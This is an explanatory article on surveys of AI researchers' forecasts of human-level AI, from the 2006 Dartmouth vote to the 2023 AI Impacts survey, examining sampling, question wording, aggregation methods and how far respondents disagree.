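# How AI researchers disagree about the pace of AI progress: evidence from conference surveys

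## What these surveys ask and what counts as disagreement

Surveys of AI researchers are one of the main sources of evidence on how quickly AI may advance. Since 2006, survey teams have asked people who attend or publish at AI conferences when machines will reach human level, how fast the field is moving and how fast it should move. Journalists and policy analysts tend to quote a single date from the results, but the individual answers often lie decades apart.

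The best-known example dates from October 2023, when AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, and several academic partners collected answers from 2,778 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, explains that the survey team wrote to people who had published in 2022 at one of six venues: five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and one journal (JMLR). The Decoder's article *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is* mistakenly calls the respondents "attendees at six leading AI conferences".

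The Decoder used the word "fragmented" mainly to describe researchers' views on AI's risks and benefits, and their split over whether development should slow down or speed up. It mentioned further down that forecasts of when machines will match humans also varied widely. Researchers can disagree about what they want and still agree on what they expect, or the reverse, so it helps to know who answered and which question they were asked.

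### Who answers

The easiest way to survey researchers is to poll people at a conference, by handing out a form or putting a question on a screen and counting the replies. Such a poll can reach students, engineers and visitors who have never published a paper. But it represents only the people who attended and replied, and the event's theme strongly influences who attends. A workshop on human-level AI, for example, will attract people interested enough in the subject to travel for it. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises from who was invited, who attended or who replied. If nobody counted the people who saw the question, the response rate can't be calculated.

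Surveying a venue's published authors solves that last problem because the team starts from a list. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues gathered about 21,800 names from published papers and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of those addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. A sample like this can represent people who publish in the field's leading venues, whether or not they attend conferences, but it leaves out anyone who builds AI systems without publishing. The survey team also points out that experts in AI research may have no particular skill at forecasting.

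The survey's 15% response rate may have skewed its results. When Grace (2024) posted them on a forum as *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader objected that researchers who see little risk in AI may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", that respondents received $50 or an equivalent, and that about 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so hardly anyone quit when they reached the questions about risk. Respondents who had scarcely thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave the same median risk as the whole sample.

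That answers the objection about risk reasonably well, but a different check is more useful for forecasts of dates. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. Industry researchers were 61% as common among those who had replied as among those who had not. People in Asia replied at 84% of the general rate. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected it about 11 years sooner than everyone else, and roughly four in ten of those who answered the HLMI question had studied there. A rough calculation suggests that correcting for the missing replies would make the combined date about a year earlier. The check cannot rule out differences of opinion unrelated to region, employer or any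 other trait the team could look up.

The organisers of an invited panel choose its members. One such panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), questions the same people repeatedly, so a change in its answers mostly reflects people changing their minds. AI Impacts had a harder time comparing its 2022 and 2023 surveys because it invited authors from two venues in 2022 and six in 2023. It had to check that respondents from the two original venues, 58% of the 2023 sample, held much the same opinions as the full sample. The drawback of a panel is that its membership depends on somebody's judgement of who counts as an expert, and its median often doesn't represent any wider population.

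### Past, expected and preferred pace

A question about the "pace" of AI can be about how fast AI has moved, how fast it will move (the expected pace), or how fast it should move (the preferred pace). In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked about all three. For the past, they asked respondents whether progress in the area of AI they had worked in longest was faster in the first or second half of their time in it. Sixty percent chose the second half and 17% the first. For the expected pace, they asked for dates and probabilities. For the preferred pace, they asked which rate of global progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Some chose a faster pace than the current one and others a slower pace, but neither group was a majority.

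The same respondents agreed fairly well about the past, gave widely different dates for future developments, and disagreed about what they wanted to happen. Their agreement about the past is weaker than it appears, because a researcher with four years in a field and one with thirty are comparing very different periods.

We can't infer how fast researchers want AI to progress from how fast they expect it to, or the reverse. One researcher may expect HLMI within ten years and want progress to slow down for that reason, while another may think HLMI is a century away and want progress to speed up. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That finding is about their preferences and doesn't show how soon they expect any particular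 development.

Two people forecasting the pace of AI progress may have different events in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that developed it, from when it spreads into widely used products and when it measurably affects the economy or security. A computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. (AGI here means, roughly, systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level.) But Sarma and colleagues do not think definitions explain all the disagreement, because people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different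 conclusions.

### How to measure the spread

In the AI Impacts surveys, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability for a given milestone. Someone might put a 10% chance on HLMI by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The fifty years between the first and last dates reflect within-person uncertainty, which is how widely one person spreads probability over possible dates. The middle date, 2045, is that person's median, the year by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached. Between-person disagreement is the distance between different people's forecasts, and is easiest to see by comparing their medians.

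A group's median is its middle answer, with half the answers above it and half below. The interquartile range spans the middle half of the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data, reports respondents' estimates of the chance that machines could take over the job of a retail salesperson by 2043. The middle half ran from 30% to 90%, so a quarter of respondents put the chance at 30% or lower and another quarter at 90% or higher.

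An aggregate forecast combines many people's forecasts into one number or curve. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs and averaged the probabilities for each year. Their much-quoted date of 2047 for HLMI is the year this average curve reaches 50%. Writers often call it the median expert's forecast, which is slightly different.

In the published chart of that curve, the narrow band around the line is a 95% confidence interval. It shows how precisely the survey team know the average, and it narrows as more people reply, but a casual reader could easily take it for the range that contains 95% of researchers' forecasts. Grace and colleagues warn in the caption that the band was thinner in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample had grown, and that respondents' predictions had not converged. According to Adamczewski, a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual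 curves would cover almost the entire plot. In its own summary of the results, AI Impacts plotted a selection of individual forecasts and remarked that people "disagreed a lot".

Some of that spread comes from the questionnaire. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content. The survey team asked half the respondents to name years for fixed probabilities and the other half to give probabilities for fixed years. The date by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance was twice as far away in the second group. Pooling the two halves to measure the spread therefore counts part of this effect as disagreement. Adamczewski concedes in a footnote that a purist might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable". The salesperson figures don't have this problem because those respondents all answered the same question in the same format.

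### Two groups with the same average

You can't tell from an average curve whether the members of a group are each uncertain or disagree with one another. Suppose there are two groups of 100 researchers. In group A, everyone forecasts that HLMI will arrive between 2030 and 2070, with every year in between equally likely. In group B, 50 people are sure it will arrive between 2030 and 2050, and the other 50 are sure it will arrive between 2050 and 2070. The table gives the chance of HLMI by each year.

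| By the year | Everyone in group A | Early half of group B | Late half of group B | Average of either group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2040 | 25% | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 2050 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 2060 | 75% | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 2070 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two groups have the same average, so a newspaper could report of either that experts see a 50% chance of HLMI by 2050. Everyone in group A would accept that statement, but no one in group B would, since half of them are certain HLMI will have arrived by then and half are certain it won't.

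The difference can be quantified using the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean date. When an aggregate forecast is a plain average of individual curves, its variance equals the average variance of the individual forecasts plus the variance of their mean dates. An even spread over *w* years has a variance of *w*²/12, so group A's variance is about 133 (40²/12), all of it within-person uncertainty. In group B, each forecast covers only 20 years, so the average individual variance is about 33. The two mean dates, 2040 and 2060, are each ten years from the centre, which adds 100. The total is again about 133, but three quarters of it is disagreement.

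If 2050 passes without HLMI, half of group B will have been wrong, while everyone in group A will have allowed for a later date.

### Telling a split from shared doubt

To tell the two kinds of group apart, analysts need the individual answers. They can start with the interquartile range of people's own medians, which is zero in group A and 20 years in group B. The real data show plenty of both disagreement between people and uncertainty within individual answers. Among the 2023 respondents who named years for fixed probabilities, Adamczewski finds a median answer of 20 years for an even chance of HLMI, with the middle 70% of answers running from 7 to 50 years. Differences in wording cannot account for this disagreement. The same respondents were also unsure individually, with median answers of 5 years for a 10% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance.

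A histogram can show that a group is split into two camps, while the interquartile range shows only that its answers are widely spread. Adamczewski plotted histograms of the probabilities that respondents' curves gave for particular years. For the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, he calls opinion "extremely polarised", because the histograms for 2080 and 2100 had one cluster near zero and another near 100%. For HLMI, he found no strong double peak in any year.

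Two peaks in this kind of plot do not prove that there are two camps. Suppose respondents' median dates were spread evenly between 2050 and 2150, and each person were confident to within five years. If they were all asked how likely the milestone is by 2100, nearly half would answer close to zero and nearly half close to 100%, even though their dates form one continuous range. A histogram of the dates is a better test for camps. The plots for full automation also pool the two question formats, which may account for part of the gap.

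Gaps between subgroups are informative if they are large compared with the spread within each subgroup. Forecasts from respondents who studied in Asia differed from the rest by 11 years, but that gap is small compared with a range of 7 to 50 years, so most of the disagreement over HLMI must be within regions. Grace and colleagues found no significant effect from time in the field or number of citations.

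LEAP compares forecasts from experts, the public and superforecasters, who are people with a measured record of accurate prediction, mostly on geopolitical questions. In spring 2026 its organisers asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by METR, an independent evaluation group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. But when the organisers asked the same groups how long a task AI would manage at that success rate by the end of 2026, all three medians were between 3 and 3.5 hours.

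## Polls taken at AI conferences, 2006 to 2018

### The vote at Dartmouth

In July 2006, Dartmouth College in New Hampshire held a conference called AI@50, fifty years after the summer workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. The organisers gave the audience wireless voting devices and asked them multiple-choice questions on each of the three days. The official conference report left out the results. Müller and Bostrom (2016) got the figures from the organisers and published some of them in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. One question was when, at the earliest, machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence".

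| Answer | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 years away | 6 | 5% |
| 11 to 25 years away | 3 | 2% |
| 26 to 50 years away | 14 | 11% |
| Over 50 years away | 50 | 41% |
| Never | 50 | 41% |

Only 23 of the 123 voters expected human-level AI by 2056. The veterans of the 1956 workshop also disagreed. John McCarthy thought it was likely but not assured by 2056, Oliver Selfridge thought computers would not reach it by then, and Ray Solomonoff thought really smart machines were not far off.

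Some of the audience's scepticism probably came from the words "every other aspect". On the same day, the organisers asked when people would understand the architecture of the brain well enough to simulate human thought on a machine, and only 15 of 110 voters (14%) said never. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* repeats the researcher Luke Muehlhauser's cautions that many of the voters were probably college students and that some may have taken the question to be partly about machine consciousness. The conference programme (Dartmouth College, 2006) mentions funding for 25 young postdocs, so at least part of the audience was junior. The published totals don't separate junior voters from senior researchers.

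### AGI-09 and the Winter Intelligence meeting

The AGI conferences are for researchers who aim directly at general-purpose intelligence, while most of the field works on narrower problems. *How long until human-level AI* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of 21 participants at AGI-09, held in Washington, DC, in March 2009. Seventeen were doing AI research at the time. The participants estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test (conversing well enough to pass as human), matching a third-grader, doing Nobel-quality science and exceeding human intelligence.

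AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives 2020 as the median date for a 10% chance of AI passing the Turing test, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. The median dates for a 50% chance were 2030 for the third-grade milestone and 2045 for Nobel-quality science.

Respondents agreed that superhuman intelligence would not come before the other milestones, but they disagreed about the order of the others. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test because a machine trying to pass as a person has to hide its superior abilities. Another thought a machine might pass a third-grade exam through better language processing, without having a child's intelligence. Some participants asked which version of the Turing test the survey team meant, and the team told them to think of an hour-long conversation, since a chatbot might get through a five-minute one. Some of the spread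 in predicted dates therefore probably reflects different ideas of the test.

Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) wrote in *How Long Till Human-Level AI*, a magazine summary of the same poll, that their results broadly agreed with the AI@50 vote. This is hard to accept, because four in five voters at Dartmouth had chosen "never" or a date after 2056, while most of the AGI-09 respondents expected human-level AI within decades.

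James Barrat and Ben Goertzel later ran a larger poll of the same community, described by Mills in *AGI-11 survey*. They emailed participants after the 2011 conference and received 60 replies, from more than 200 registrations. Nearly half of the respondents expected AGI before 2030, but the question was vaguer than the earlier poll's because it let each respondent define AGI.

In January 2011, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute polled participants at its Winter Intelligence conference. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 responses, a response rate of about 41%. The survey defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that could substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median dates for reaching this level were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for a 50%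 chance and 2150 for a 90% chance.

This poll, unlike most of the others, has published quartiles. The middle half of the dates by which respondents saw a 50% chance ran from 2040 to 2080, with the earliest at 2030 and the latest at 3050. Two respondents implied that it would never happen. The median 10% and 90% dates were 122 years apart, which suggests that individual respondents were also very unsure.

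For a question about consequences, Sandberg and Bostrom looked at the individual forms and found that many people had given strong weight to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad" outcomes. The group's combined answers put the most weight on these two outcomes, which could be misread as a split between optimists and pessimists.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Between November 2012 and mid-2013, Müller and Bostrom sent one short questionnaire to four groups, about 550 people in all. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. This is a lower bar than the later AI Impacts definition, which covers every task. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) warns that HLMI can stand for "human-level" or "high-level" machine intelligence, and that its definition varies between surveys. Müller and Bostrom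 conceded that they should have explained "most", which could mean most kinds of profession or the professions that most people work in.

Two of the groups were conference audiences:

- PT-AI: participants in a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organised. Most were theorists, and many were critical of large claims about AI.
- AGI: participants in the 2012 AGI conference in Oxford and a companion meeting on the impacts and risks of AGI. Müller and Bostrom hosted both.
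- EETN: members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, all of them published researchers.
- TOP100: the hundred most-cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft's academic search engine.

The table gives each group's median dates, with the mean and standard deviation for the 50% date.

| Group | Invited | Replied | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Mean 50% date | Standard deviation (years) |
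|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 2092 | 166 |
| AGI | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 2073 | 144 |
| EETN | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 2097 | 200 |
| TOP100 | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 2072 | 110 |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 2081 | 153 |

The combined median for an even chance is 2040, the same as the AGI group's, although the other three groups had medians of 2048 to 2050. The AGI audience supplied 72 of the 170 replies, so the combined figure largely reflects the views of one conference's audience rather than those of AI experts in general. Somewhat fewer than 170 people replied, because Müller and Bostrom counted members of two groups twice.

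The groups' median dates for HLMI were only 4 years apart for a 10% chance and 10 years apart for an even chance, but 28 years apart for a 90% chance. They disagreed more about what would follow. The median AGI respondent gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of reaching HLMI, while the median TOP100 respondent gave 50%.

It's harder to tell how much individuals differed within each group. The standard deviations were 110 to 200 years for events that the median respondent placed less than 40 years away, but respondents could choose any year up to 5000, so a single very late answer could produce a figure that large. If 28 of the TOP100 respondents had named 2050 and the last had named 2650, the mean would be 2071 and the standard deviation about 110 years, which almost exactly matches the published results. The real answers no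 doubt varied more than in this example, but the quartiles from the Winter Intelligence meeting are a better guide to how much people at this kind of event disagreed.

Respondents could also tick "never". Seven did so for the 50% date and 28 for the 90% date, and Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the medians. Leaving out the seven makes little difference, but counting the 28 as later than any named year could well have moved the combined 90% date beyond 2075.

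People who think the subject is confused may not have answered. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To find out what other non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random from the PT-AI and TOP100 groups and pressed them by personal email. Three replied. The two from TOP100 gave earlier dates than their group's median, and the one from PT-AI gave a later date. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but three replies are too few to rule it out, and those who ignored the emails may have been more sceptical.

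### Walsh's experts and non-experts

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at UNSW Sydney, objected that only the 29 TOP100 respondents were leading experts, and that people who work on AGI might be predisposed to expect it early. In early 2017, he used the same definition of HLMI to survey three other groups: 200 authors from two general AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of The Conversation, a news site that publishes articles by academics (Walsh 2017, *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*). The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 for the AI authors, 2065 for the robotics experts and 2039 for the readers.

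The median date for a 90% chance was 2109 among the AI authors, 2118 among the robotics experts and 2060 among the readers. The two expert dates are uncertain because the last year Walsh offered was 2100, followed by "after 2100" and "never". He estimated medians by interpolating between options, so any median beyond 2100 depends on how he treated an open-ended answer.

The readers may not have been typical of the public either. They found the survey through an article about a program that had just beaten top poker players, which could have made rapid progress seem more likely. However, GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* found even earlier expectations in a survey of the American public, whose median answer was a 54% chance by 2028. But the public doesn't always expect faster progress than experts. It gave the latest date on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 question about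 eight-hour software tasks.

Walsh pointed out that Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave forecasts closest to those of his non-experts. The AGI audience explains only part of this, because the TOP100 and EETN groups had few or no ties to AGI research and their median of 2050 was still 11 years earlier than that of Walsh's AI authors. Some of the difference could be due to chance, since the two groups gave only 55 replies in total. The invitation may also have mattered, because it said the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence.

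Walsh also describes a poll that the AI researcher Oren Etzioni ran in 2016 to check Müller and Bostrom's results. Etzioni asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when "superintelligence" would arrive, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, none said within 10 years, 7.5% said 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said more than 25 years and 25% said never. The two surveys conflict less than they appear to, because Müller and Bostrom's median respondent would probably have chosen "more than 25 years" too. That respondent expected HLMI around 2040 and gave only a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of it.

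### ICML, IJCAI and HLAI in 2018

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) made the most direct comparison between general and specialised audiences. In summer 2018 they approached randomly chosen attendees at ICML and IJCAI, two general AI conferences held back to back in Stockholm, and at HLAI, a Prague conference on human-level AI that included that year's AGI conference. They collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete replies, 119 from Stockholm and 45 from Prague.

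The survey asked about "human tasks", meaning everything that people are currently paid to do, and avoided terms such as AGI. Some questions were about many specialised systems that could together do a given share of those tasks, and others were about a single, broadly capable system. The table gives the median answers in years from 2018.

| Share of paid tasks | Done by | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
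|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Specialised systems | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% | Specialised systems | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | One broad system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99% | Specialised systems | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 99% | One broad system | 30 | 50 | 100 |

For specialised systems, the forecast wait for an even chance is 25 years if they must perform 90% of tasks and 50 years if they must perform 99%. Müller and Bostrom's definition did not specify what share of tasks counts as "most", so respondents who interpreted the word differently could easily appear to disagree by decades.

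Respondents also estimated what share of tasks AI could already do and how that share would grow. The median estimate was 21.5% for 2018, 40% for five years later and 60% for ten years later, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the answers covered the entire possible range. Some of these researchers disagreed even about what AI could do at the time.

The specialised audience at HLAI expected faster progress than attendees of ICML and IJCAI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compared the conferences using a regression that held job, region and gender constant. If they used natural logarithms, the coefficients imply that HLAI attendees' even-chance dates were about half as far away as other attendees' in four of the five scenarios. For example, if an ICML or IJCAI attendee expected one broad system to do 99% of tasks in 50 years, a comparable HLAI attendee would have expected it in about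 23. The gap was smaller, and statistically weaker, for the scenario in which specialised systems do half of all tasks.

In most of the scenarios, HLAI attendees were about as uncertain as everyone else in proportion to how long they expected to wait. The paper describes them as less uncertain because their 10% and 90% dates were closer together, but halving the wait until each date also halves the gap between the dates.

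Even so, the conference someone attended was a weak predictor of their individual forecast. Together, the traits in the model explained only 6% to 16% of the variation in even-chance dates (on the logarithmic scale), so most of the disagreement was between people with the same kind of job, from the same region and at the same type of conference.

The World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* (2018) reports a separate poll of HLAI attendees by two AI companies, GoodAI and SingularityNET. In that poll, 37% expected human-level AI within 10 years, another 28% said it would take 20 years, and 2% said never. The article doesn't give the number of respondents. On the last day of the conference, several speakers offered their own dates, partly as a joke. SingularityNET's chief executive, Ben Goertzel, chose his sixtieth birthday, 8 December 2026, and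 Kenneth Stanley of Uber AI Labs said "between 20 and 2,000 years".

### Do AGI conferences attract people who expect AGI soon?

These results support the first half of Walsh's objection, that AGI audiences forecast earlier dates than other AI researchers. Public statements follow the same pattern. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorted predictions made since 2000 by profession and found a median of 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. A greater willingness to reply might have exaggerated the gap in 2012, when the AGI group had the highest response rate, but it can't explain the gap in 2018. Going by Gruetzemacher and colleagues' own counts, 38% of those approached at HLAI completed the survey, against 42% at ICML and IJCAI. (The paper prints a higher rate for HLAI, which doesn't fit those counts.)

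AI Impacts argues in *Selection bias from optimistic experts* that the AGI researchers' dates are probably too early. People who already think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to go into AGI research, so the group would lean towards early dates even if its members learned nothing from their work. AI Impacts thinks this bias is likely to account for at most the gap of roughly two decades. It also concedes that AGI researchers may know more about the problem than people who work on narrow applications.

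The shape of the forecasts doesn't show why AGI researchers expect AI sooner than other researchers do. In *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon*, AI Impacts considered the forecasts each explanation would produce. If AGI researchers underestimated how long their own projects would take, all their waiting times might shrink by the same proportion. If the field selected for optimists, their dates would look like the early part of other researchers' dates. If they had real expertise, their dates might fall in a narrower band. AI Impacts concluded that all of these would give similar-looking graphs. The halved dates of 2018 look most like the first pattern, but selection for optimists would also tend to bring the dates closer together.

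The evidence that optimism draws people into the field is weaker for AI research as a whole. If it did, AI researchers should expect HLMI sooner than outsiders do, but the AI authors in Walsh's survey expected it 22 years later than the non-experts. In the public statements, people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists predicted later dates than AI researchers did, with a median of 2101, but there were only six such predictions.

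### What the small samples can support

None of these early polls is precise enough to give a date to within a decade. The AGI-09 poll had 21 respondents. In a random sample of that size, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs from the sixth-earliest answer to the sixth-latest, which covers about half the sample. The respondents also weren't a random sample of AI researchers, which adds an error that can't be calculated.

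Small polls are more useful for showing that a group disagrees. Answers from 21 people are enough to show that AGI specialists disagreed about whether a machine would pass the Turing test before it did Nobel-quality science. The direction of the gap between AGI specialists and other researchers is also fairly certain, because it was the same in 2012 and 2018 despite different questions and recruitment methods.

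Comparisons over time are risky because the polls reached different groups. Respondents gave human-level machine intelligence an even chance by 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's survey and by 2061 in Walsh's survey about five years later, but roughly half of that difference disappears if the AGI audience is excluded. Results from general researchers were steadier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers newly contacted in 2019 gave an even chance by 2060, within a year of the date from Walsh's AI authors.

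## The 2023 survey of 2,778 authors: dates and wording

Each of the polls up to 2018 had its own audience and its own definition of human-level AI, so it's hard to separate a change of opinion from a change of question. The AI Impacts surveys are easier to compare because the survey team asked authors at leading venues almost the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The team also gave different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups, which makes it possible to measure how much the wording affects the answers.

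### Payment, invitations and random versions

Grace and colleagues published the full account of the 2023 survey in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, two years after collecting the answers. Before the main mailing, they tested whether payment would raise the response rate. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), they picked two random groups of 1,003 authors and offered each person in one group $50 and the other group nothing. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. They sent the remaining invitations on 15 October 2023, followed by reminders, and closed the survey on 24 October. The median respondent took about 16 minutes.

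A response rate of 15% is ordinary for a mailing of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Another 492 people, 15% of everyone who opened the 2023 survey, left without answering anything. AI Impacts notes that they could have seen only the first three pages.

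Authors with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the general rate, and women's share of respondents was 66% of their share of non-respondents. Neither gap should shift the dates much, because the team found no significant link between these traits and forecasts for HLMI. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so the survey did not mainly attract enthusiasts for the topic.

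Each respondent saw only part of the questionnaire. One random group forecast when HLMI would arrive (1,714 usable answers), and another forecast when labour would be fully automated (774). Each person also forecast when AI would be able to do four of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, which gave about 250 estimates per task.

The team also randomly assigned each respondent one of two answer formats to use throughout. In the fixed-probabilities format, people said how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, they gave the chance of reaching it within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI, the last period was 40 years instead of 50, a mistake from an earlier survey that the team kept so that results would stay comparable.

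Respondents were randomly assigned a version, so the groups should have held much the same opinions on average. A large difference between their answers therefore has to come from the questions.

### From three answers to one curve

Suppose a respondent sees a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. These three points don't give the respondent's chance for 30 years, so the team fits a smooth curve to them. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves that starts at zero years and can have a long tail of late dates. Two numbers determine the curve: its shape *k* and its scale *θ*, which is in years. The probability density at *t* years after the survey is

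*f*(*t*) = *t*ᵏ⁻¹ exp(−*t*/*θ*) / (Γ(*k*) *θ*ᵏ)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which makes the total probability equal 1. The chance that HLMI arrives within *t* years, *F*(*t*), is the area under this density from zero to *t*.

For each respondent, a program searches for the *k* and *θ* that bring the curve closest to the three answers. If the respondent gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ for the times *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃, it minimises the sum of the squared errors:

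(*p*₁ − *F*(*t*₁))² + (*p*₂ − *F*(*t*₂))² + (*p*₃ − *F*(*t*₃))²

In the example, *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 17 give chances of about 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 years and 88% at 50 years, very close to the respondent's answers.

The aggregate forecast is the plain average of the *N* respondents' curves:

*A*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ɴ(*t*)] / *N*

For HLMI in the 2023 survey, *A*(*t*) reaches 50% at 24 years, which gives the headline date of 2047.

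A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. Adamczewski inspected the individual fits and found that more than 15% were extremely poor. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. These errors matter little for the headline date. The average hardly moved when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points.

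Every gamma curve also rises to 100% eventually, so this method can't represent the view that HLMI may never arrive. If a respondent typed "never", the team recorded 100 million years. Very few respondents seem to have done so. The mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, which is what four such entries among 875 people would produce. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 28 of 170 respondents chose "never" for the 90% date. The two surveys defined HLMI differently, but they also differed in how people could answer "never". Müller and Bostrom provided it as an option, while AI Impacts respondents had to type the word into a field meant for a number.

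### The headline dates and the answers behind them

The aggregate forecast in 2023 gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and 50% by 2047. For full automation of labour, it gave 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116. Adamczewski tabulated the individual answers, which vary widely. In the tables below, 15% of respondents gave the low figure or less, and 15% gave the high figure or more.

Years until each probability (fixed-probabilities format):

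| Milestone | Chance | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| HLMI | 50% | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| HLMI | 90% | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Full automation | 10% | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Full automation | 50% | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Full automation | 90% | 35 | 100 | 500 |

Probability within each period (fixed-years format):

| Milestone | Period | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
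| HLMI | 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| HLMI | 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| HLMI | 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| Full automation | 10 years | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Full automation | 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |
| Full automation | 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% |

Hardly any respondent's own forecast matched the aggregate's 10% chance of full automation by 2037. In the fixed-probabilities group, the median respondent expected it to take 40 years, until 2063, for the chance to reach 10%. In the fixed-years group, the median respondent gave a 0% chance within 10 years and 2% within 20. The mean for 20 years was 12% because a minority gave much higher figures. Most of the aggregate's probability for early dates comes from that minority.

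Sceptics push the late part of the average curve later. Using the survey team's own method, Adamczewski found that the average curve reaches 80% in 2110 for HLMI but not until 2843 for full automation. Yet the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities group expected a 90% chance of full automation within a century.

Adamczewski also combined the two milestones, with equal weight, to show the range of opinion about automating all tasks or occupations. The middle half of respondents put the chance between 1% and 60% by 2048, and between 25% and 100% by 2103.

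Respondents may not have realised how much they disagreed. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how far their view of HLMI's timing differed from the typical AI researcher's, and 44% said "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". Yet in the fixed-probabilities group, about three in ten put the date by which HLMI had an even chance of arriving either within 7 years or at least 50 years away. Some of these people presumably thought their views were more typical than they were, or didn't regard a difference of decades as a lot.

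### Tasks and occupations

The HLMI question was about tasks, and the full-automation question was about occupations. The team told both groups to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". The aggregate forecast put full automation 69 years after HLMI, compared with 77 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in the 2022 survey. Yet an occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, and full automation should come no later than HLMI.

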